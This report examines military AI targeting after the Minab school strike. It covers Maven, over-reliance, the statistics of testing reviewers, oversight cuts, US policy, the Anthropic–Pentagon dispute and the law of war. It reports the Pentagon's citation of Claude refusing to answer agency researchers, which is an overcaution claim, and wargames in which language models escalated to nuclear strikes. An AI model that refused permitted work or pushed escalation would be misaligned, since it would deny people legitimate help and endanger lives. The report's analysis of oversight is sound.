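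The commanders in CNN's account made a third kind of mistake. They went ahead despite a correct warning from the system, so they relied on it too little, whereas the staff had relied on it too much. If the inquiry confirms that the warnings covered the school's own record, the main responsibility would shift from people who didn't know the data was out of date to people who did. Over-reliance on AI would then have played a smaller part in the strike than the September reports suggest.

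### What the Pentagon has not published

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead the investigation. The general submitted the findings in April 2026, and officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had still not released the report by 27 November.

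Almost everything known about Maven's role therefore comes from people who would not give their names, and several points that would decide how much blame the software deserves are still open:

- whether the school's own record carried a warning, and who approved it if so;
- what Maven displayed about the age of the intelligence;
- whether software or a person moved the site onto the first-day list, and whether a language model was involved;
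- how many people looked at the target in the final days, and for how long.

Investigators could probably answer most of these questions from the logs of a system like Maven, without having to rely on what tired staff remember about a file they may have seen for a few minutes.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached conclusions about responsibility without access to those logs. It reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as was another strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day. These findings concern what the military should have checked, and do not depend on whether a person or a program failed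 to check it.

Cooper told the House of Representatives in May that the explosion at the school was linked to a US attack. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. A court in Tehran held the first hearing on 24 November in a civil case that victims' relatives have brought against the United States.

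## What the tests do not measure, and who checks

Before letting software propose targets, a commander needs to know how often it will be wrong and how often the staff will notice. The Air Force's tests of AI co-pilots provide some evidence about the software's mistakes but almost none about whether people catch them.

### Three ways to score a human and a machine

A test of an AI co-pilot can measure three quantities:

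- *Machine accuracy* is the share of the machine's recommendations that are right.
- *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right, after a person has accepted or rejected each recommendation.
- *The catch rate* is the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the person stops.

| Test | Machine accuracy | Team accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | No safety disengagements; results of the fights withheld | None published | None published |
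| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | 27 intercepts, from an unknown number of attempts | None published | None published |
| DASH 3 battle plans, 2025 | 97% for the best system | None published | None published |
| Learjet trial of Stanford's assistant | None published | Results awaited | None published |

The Air Force has published much more about speed and workload, but neither shows whether anyone checks the machine's advice.

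Skitka's simulator study did measure how often people catch an automated aid's errors. The 40 students who had the aid received a total of 240 wrong instructions and rejected about 35 percent of them. If targeting staff did equally well with software that is right 97 percent of the time, they would miss about 20 of the 30 errors in every 1,000 recommendations.

Team accuracy is a poor substitute for the catch rate. In the earlier model, team accuracy was 96.6 percent with a reviewer who caught half of the errors and 97.0 percent with one who approved nearly everything. A tester would need about 30,000 recommendations for each reviewer to detect that difference reliably, and would then rank the careless reviewer higher.

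### Clean flights and the rule of three

Even after *n* flights without a failure, a system's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the system fails at a true rate of *r* and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce that record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest remaining rate is the one that makes (1 − *r*)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which is about 3/*n*.

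| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 120 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A system that fails on one flight in eight could therefore still complete 24 flights without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but 24 flights are too few to show that. At a failure rate of 12 percent, there would have been about 120 mistakes among the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war.

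Safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the X-62A's 21 dogfight flights in 2023, but a sample that small is consistent with a disengagement rate as high as about 14 percent per flight. That figure also covers only failures dangerous enough to make a safety pilot take over.

Besides test flights, engineers have evidence from simulators, which can run thousands of trials overnight. Those trials are informative to the extent that the simulator resembles real flight, and the manager of the dogfighting programme reported some differences between the two. A simulator for targeting would also have to reproduce an enemy who hides and deceives.

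The 97 percent score in DASH 3 is also uncertain because the Air Force has not published how many plans it is based on. If judges scored 100 independent plans, a score of 97 percent would be consistent with a true rate of about 92 to 99 percent. With 33 plans, the range would be about 85 to over 99 percent.

Choosing the highest scorer among several systems makes luck a bigger part of the winning score. Suppose all seven teams in DASH 3 had built equally good software that was right 90 percent of the time, and judges scored 33 plans from each. The top score would be 97 percent or more about two times in three, just by chance. Retesting the winner on new problems would remove this bias.

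A company that generates 6,000 plans for 20 problems has in some respects run only 20 trials, because plans for the same problem tend to have the same faults.

### How many errors a tester has to plant

To measure the catch rate, a tester has to know which recommendations are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. If a reviewer's true catch rate is *d* and he faces *n* wrong recommendations, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence is

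1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*).

The margin is widest when *d* is 0.5. The tester then needs about 96 planted errors to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points, and about 384 to get within five, because halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

In the simulated take-offs at Telluride, two pilots received wrong advice about their flaps, and both crashed. Two cases are weak evidence of how often pilots miss such errors. Even if pilots caught 78 percent of them, two pilots would both miss the error about one time in 20.

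Planting errors at a realistic rate makes the test long. If 3 percent of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer must go through 3,200 of them to see 96 errors, which takes about 53 hours at a minute each. If half were wrong, 192 recommendations would be enough, but the reviewer would soon learn to distrust everything, as the Australian trainees did with their labels, and would probably catch more errors than in normal work.

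Sharing the work among four reviewers cuts it to about 13 hours each, which would fit in one of the Air Force's two-week experiments. But the result is less precise, because a careless reviewer misses many of the 24 errors he is given. If each reviewer's results are even slightly correlated (0.1), the 96 errors provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 18. Adding reviewers improves precision more than giving each reviewer more errors to find.

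The tester must also count how many correct recommendations each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer could otherwise score 100 percent by rejecting everything. To test for errors of omission, the tester must remove correct warnings or labels instead of planting wrong ones.

### From checklists to targets

Even a precise catch rate applies only to errors, people and conditions like those in the test. A pilot who doubts an assistant's advice about a hydraulic failure can open the manual, if he has time, and he will soon see whether the advice worked. An analyst usually has neither check and, unlike the pilot, does not have his own life at stake.

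The type of error matters as much as the type of task. A test that hid mislabelled trucks in a video feed would measure how well analysts question labels on trucks, but it would show very little about whether they would question a ten-year-old database entry, as somebody needed to do at Minab.

The people in these trials also differ from a crew at war. Test pilots look for faults as part of their job, and volunteers know that a researcher is watching them. A tired crew might check less, although officers accountable for a real strike might check more. Experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results, so there is no sound way to adjust a volunteer's score for exhaustion. Testing people at the end of a night shift would be more reliable.

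The effects of long use are harder to reproduce in a test. The Air Force's battle-planning experiments last about two weeks, while Patriot crews grew more dependent on their system over two decades. Repeating the same test on the same unit every few months would show whether the unit was catching a smaller share of the system's errors.

The software may change before anyone can do that. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that testing software once and deploying it forever no longer works for generative models, because they do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. A unit that reviews 100 recommendations a day from software with a 3 percent error rate would need 32 days of normal work to encounter 96 errors, even if it could identify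 every one afterwards.

Kane and Chaudhry expect both too much deference to fluent recommendations and the opposite problem, in which operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and work around it. A rushed test can plausibly lead to both, with crews deferring to the model until its first serious mistake and ignoring it afterwards.

### Ten AI projects and three filled posts

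Someone with authority has to ask for this evidence, because collecting it costs money and the results may be embarrassing. One candidate is the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, part of the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Its job includes building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* covers projects such as automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO asked ten military organisations about one project each and compared the answers with six "tenets" from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, officials gave these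 answers:

- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- Six had identified risks in using the system in operations.

Some of these answers are less alarming in context. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage and that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. She added that the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding department instruction. A careful team should find risks, so the four projects that had found none may deserve more attention than the six that had.

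EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the other seven officials expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs. This would help track the machine's accuracy, but measuring the catch rate would also require someone to record what people did with each output and later establish which outputs were wrong.

Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO cautions against generalising from them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, finding three uncertain officials would be consistent with uncertainty at anywhere from 7 to 65 percent of projects. The officials also answered between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed.

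The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had interfered.

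Evaluators can also lack access to what they need to examine. The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A tester who can't see inside a model can still measure a catch rate by planting errors in its output, but will find it harder to predict which errors the model is likely to make, and so which ones to plant.

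The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rejects this trade-off. He told Military Times that people should see responsible AI and AI that works in operations as the same thing, because testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do.

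Other parts of the Pentagon have more power to remove tests than to demand them. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. They consider much of its work overdue, but note that a June 2026 presidential memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI without assigning an office or money to ensure it.

### Cuts to the operational test office

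The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has a stronger legal position. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over rifles that jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. US law defines operational testing as field testing under "realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment suits "typical military users". A test with tired analysts and planted errors fits that definition well.

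In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he said the changes would save $300 million a year, and that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

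The office also removed many weapon programmes from its oversight list, which fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so not every removal meant less scrutiny. The number of programmes for each authorised civilian post still rose, from about two before the cuts to nearly six just after them, and was just under four after the partial recovery. These ratios leave out military staff and the contractors whose support Hegseth ended.

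Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office dissolved its directorate for emerging technologies while building up new units for cyber and space.

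In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" fast-track route, which skips some of the usual steps to deliver weapons sooner. The route is outside the office's formal mandate, and staff feared that the armed services could use it to avoid the tests the law requires. A military that wants new AI quickly has a reason to prefer such routes.

GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with one. Hegseth argues that accepting more risk in buying weapons reduces the risk to troops, who may otherwise wait years for something they need. His argument is strongest for faults that users will notice and report, such as a jammed gun, and much weaker for over-reliance, because crews can't report machine errors they don't notice.

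Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Congress separately ordered a report on the effects of the cuts, which DOT&E had not delivered by May. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former Pentagon acquisition chief William LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had the "clout" to get problems fixed. He said that DOT&E's annual report works because the press picks it up and Congress pays attention.

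On 30 July 2026 the office took 25 years of those unclassified reports off its public website, and only people with a military access card can now open them. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since an enemy could use a report on how often crews miss a system's errors to decide which errors to provoke. But the law requires a public version, as lawmakers argued in a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026).

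## What US policy and international rules require of humans

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, governs how engineers design weapons and which officials approve them. It barely covers software that only recommends targets. An officer who approves such a recommendation is bound mainly by the law of war, most of which predates this software.

### "Designed to allow" human judgment

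The directive's central clause requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because the clause applies to design, a weapon that shows its operator the target and allows time to abort meets the requirement even if the operator never looks at the screen.

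The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Approving a strike without reading the file arguably falls short of appropriate care, but the directive does not specify how much checking is enough.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 version's phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision and co-wrote the aircraft-recognition experiments, defends the flexible wording as a way to cope with new technology. His argument has some merit, because requiring a person to approve every shot would have made Patriot nearly useless against Scuds, while the same rule for a planned strike on a building would have little downside. But without a definition of the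 standard, it is hard to show that an officer has breached it.

Horowitz told reporters at the time that the directive also does not ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive applies only to the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive also covers fully autonomous weapons and sets out how officials approve them. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon.

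### Software that only recommends targets

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or "systems that are not weapon systems", among other things. Maven does not fire weapons, so it seems to belong to the last group.

The boundary is not always clear, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that Maven also performs. Such a weapon may identify possible targets, alert an operator to them and rank the ones the operator has selected, as long as the operator still chooses what to engage. The policy could therefore cover ranking software when a company builds it into a missile launcher but not when the same software runs on a headquarters computer.

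The policy requires senior Pentagon officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive ones, but exempts them from this review.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, recommending a building | Apparently not | No |
| A Tomahawk fired at coordinates a person chose | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
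| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon | Probably not, because of an exemption for defending crewed sites against fast attacks |
| A drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes |

The Minab strike probably complied with the directive's rules on autonomy. People set the coordinates, and the missiles flew to them.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's testing requirements and its clause on human judgment would then apply. This change alone would not trigger the senior review, because a platform whose users choose each target would count as semi-autonomous. A broad definition could also cover every database and map that planners use, and the Pentagon would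 then have to say which of them matter.

### The revision that was due in September

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the best public guide to the policy.

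The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision might emphasise. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop satisfies that definition. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

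Two of the memorandum's other orders could do more to reduce over-reliance. One gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to create a curriculum that teaches staff what AI systems can do and where they fail. The other set the same deadline for standard methods of testing AI. Those methods could include planting errors and measuring how often people catch them, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

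According to NDTV, the April 2026 targeting doctrine has a new chapter on the future, which suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, although earlier editions appeared online.

### The "AI-first" strategy and the new command

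On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and launched seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. In June the Pentagon announced that it would field such a network, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

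The strategy treats delay as the main danger. Its 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models leaves little time to learn how often staff catch a model's mistakes. GAO's review suggests that some project teams had no firm plans to monitor their systems even before the deadline existed.

Most of the organisations created since then deal with drones and other uncrewed systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance from Project Agincourt, the team setting it up. The plan is to have a nominee for commander by early January and the command itself by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon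 Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

A command of this kind could help by making one organisation responsible for doctrine and joint training for people who supervise autonomous weapons. The Patriot and Aegis histories show how much both matter. But analysts who review Maven's recommendations at Centcom do not operate autonomous weapons, so the new command would have no obvious responsibility for them unless its remit grew.

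### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also started a dispute over who decides what a military may do with a commercial AI model. Hegseth ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

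The dispute reached a crisis point within two weeks, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

- *24 February 2026.* Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term.
- *26 February.* Anthropic refused.
- *3 March.* Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk".
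- *6 March.* The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons with no human involved, and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon cited as evidence one case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at an agency, and another in which Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms.

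Both sides had a reasonable point. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that it will work, and a government, unlike a software company, can be voted out. On the other hand, the company knows more than its customer about where the model fails, and a customer that dislikes a product's terms can usually decline it without declaring the seller a security risk.

The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under that law as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public statements, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also issued a permanent injunction.

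The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that the risk need not involve bad intent, and the dissenting judge disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also found that the order was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy on AI safety.

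The exclusion therefore remains in force despite Anthropic's win in California. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

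Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI reached an agreement just as Anthropic's deadline passed. The contract language OpenAI published permits use for all lawful purposes, but bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The strength of that promise depends on Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the president has since told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

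Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026) read this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

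Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits both allow a model to propose targets to a person who approves them. Claude was reportedly doing this inside Maven on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. Even if Anthropic had won every argument with the Pentagon, its contract would still have left over-reliance for the staff who used its model to deal with.

### What Congress has passed and what is pending

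The defence authorization act for 2026, which is in force, adds a little transparency. Its Section 1061, like Directive 3000.09, deals with weapons. The section concerns notifying Congress of waivers under the directive and covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The Senate's bill for 2027 goes much further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that would turn the directive's review process into law and explain what human judgment involves. The systems it covers would have to:

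- let human operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down;
- switch safely to manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selected target.

The last of these would have helped after Minab, where outsiders still don't know why the school was moved onto the first day's list. The bill would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Patriot's near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991 remained anecdotes, and a record of them might have given Hawley's warnings more weight. Another provision would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills troops need to keep.

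Unlike the directive, the bill would also cover planning software. NOTUS reports that it would require the military to incorporate "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it plans attacks with AI. The bill doesn't describe what that judgment would involve in a planning cell, so a commander could probably comply just by signing the plan. The bill would also have DOT&E, the operational test office, test these systems under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

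The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind but would leave the details to the department. The House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version failed a procedural vote that month and has not reached the floor since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise, and Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that they could release the final text within days. It is unclear whether the Senate's rules on human judgment will survive. The bill expires if Congress does not enact it by 3 January 2027, and the new Democratic majorities would then start again. The likely chairman of the Senate committee would be Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal on which the Senate's AI rules are largely based.

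### The exception for nuclear weapons

US policy is firmest about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence authorization act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections.

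Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from taking the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions. The policy in the 2025 act still stands, and the Senate's bill would add an outright ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The word "informing" in the 2022 review covers the advice as well as the decision, while the understanding with China and the Senate's ban cover only the decision. A president with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack would make that decision himself, but software might have identified the missiles, estimated their targets and ranked his options. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee left it out.

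Wargames give some reason to worry about such advice. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models each run a simulated world of eight countries, and found that all five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to nuclear strikes. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. These rates do not predict what the models would advise in a real crisis, because they were playing fictional leaders in games that offered nuclear options. The games also did not include a human who could reject the advice. The results do suggest that a president who asks a model for options should not assume its advice will reflect his reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

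### What the law of war requires of an attacker

The law of war has no special rule for AI, but it places three duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack.

- *Distinction.* Attackers may aim only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian buildings.
- *Proportionality.* They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
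- *Precautions.* They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic duties as binding. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

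The duty to verify is the closest these rules come to banning over-reliance. It falls on people, so officers cannot meet it by pointing out that the software recommended the target. But the law judges them by what they could reasonably have known and done at the time, and relying on a machine can be reasonable, just as commanders have long relied on radar operators and analysts without repeating their work.

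Whether the reliance is reasonable depends on what the commander knows about the system. If tests show that it mislabels one building in 1,000 and that his staff catch most of those errors, he has a good argument that it is. If nobody has measured either rate, as appears to be the case for most of these systems, he has only the system's reputation to go on, and his argument is weaker. It is weaker still if he relies on the system for something it was never built to do, as some of Centcom's staff reportedly did when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

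What counts as "feasible" also depends on the time and technology available. A pilot under fire can verify very little, while a staff that prepares a target list over several weeks can verify much more. Software could make more checks feasible by flagging the files that most need another review. A military that buys software to find targets faster might then struggle to argue that checking them faster was not feasible.

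Proportionality is harder to hand over to software. A program can estimate that a strike will kill four civilians, but the commander must still judge whether four deaths are excessive for this target and consider how uncertain the estimate is. Even a correct calculation can produce a badly wrong estimate if the program treats a building as empty because a database lists no residents.

The law is weaker at punishing individuals. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An officer who honestly but carelessly trusted a machine will often not meet that standard, even though his country remains responsible for an unlawful strike. The UN mission's finding that the failure at Minab "went beyond negligence" is therefore important to whether anyone could face trial.

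### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, commits endorsing states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

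The clause applies to all military AI, so it covers Maven and the battle-planning tools as well as weapons. It also covers officers who approve recommendations, even if they have never used the software. It is weak because it is voluntary and relies on training, and a lecture on automation bias may help no more than the warning Skitka gave her students. A country could comply fully and still give each reviewer 20 seconds per target.

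The UN talks in Geneva aim for stronger rules, but only for autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them there since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and they gave a group of experts until the convention's 2026 review conference to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by the same year. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a text.

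Much of the argument is about how to describe the human's role. Many governments and campaigners want a requirement of "meaningful human control". The United States instead bases its position on the directive's phrase, and CNAS (2023) observed that a Pentagon change to that wording would have been very significant. Negotiators have tried to find a compromise in drafts that use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

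The drafts define the weapons as systems that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A missile fired at a building on Maven's list after an officer has approved the target falls outside that definition. A treaty based on it could ban drones that choose their own targets without restricting strikes that an officer approves in 20 seconds.

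## The case for a human in the loop, and the objections

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. People who want such a rule give four main reasons: people catch errors that machines make, people know things that are missing from the data, someone has to answer for a killing, and waiting for a person slows the killing down. An objection to one of these reasons may not apply to the others. For example, a reviewer who never catches an error still slows the process.

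### Catching the machine's errors

People and machines make different mistakes, so a person may see at a glance what software has missed. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to detect Marines. They turned somersaults, crouched under a cardboard box or, in one case, pretended to be a tree, all of which a human guard would surely have noticed.

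But a guard watches the whole scene, while an officer who approves targets sees only what the software has flagged. The software did not flag the box, so nobody would have asked the officer about it. Requiring approval can prevent errors of commission, but it does little about errors of omission.

The usual objection is that a rushed reviewer catches little, as with the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target. Supporters of the rule can answer that reviewers should then get more time, but time alone may not be enough. According to Semafor, reviewers normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. At Minab, reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

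A required reviewer can also create the false sense of security that Kahn describes. Suppose a command will use targeting software without human approval only if at most 3 percent of its targets are wrong, but will accept 5 percent if an officer approves each target. The officer then has to catch 40 percent of the errors to bring the rate of wrong strikes back to 3 percent. The students in Skitka's simulator caught about 35 percent of wrong instructions, and the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent. A reviewer who catches too few errors can therefore leave civilians worse off if his presence persuades a commander to accept less accurate software.

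Machines may also judge better than stressed soldiers. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. She blames confirmation bias for two of the worst American strikes there, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021. Software does not get frightened or tired, and in DASH 3 the best system's plans were viable far more often than human planners' plans. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each accident attracts more attention.

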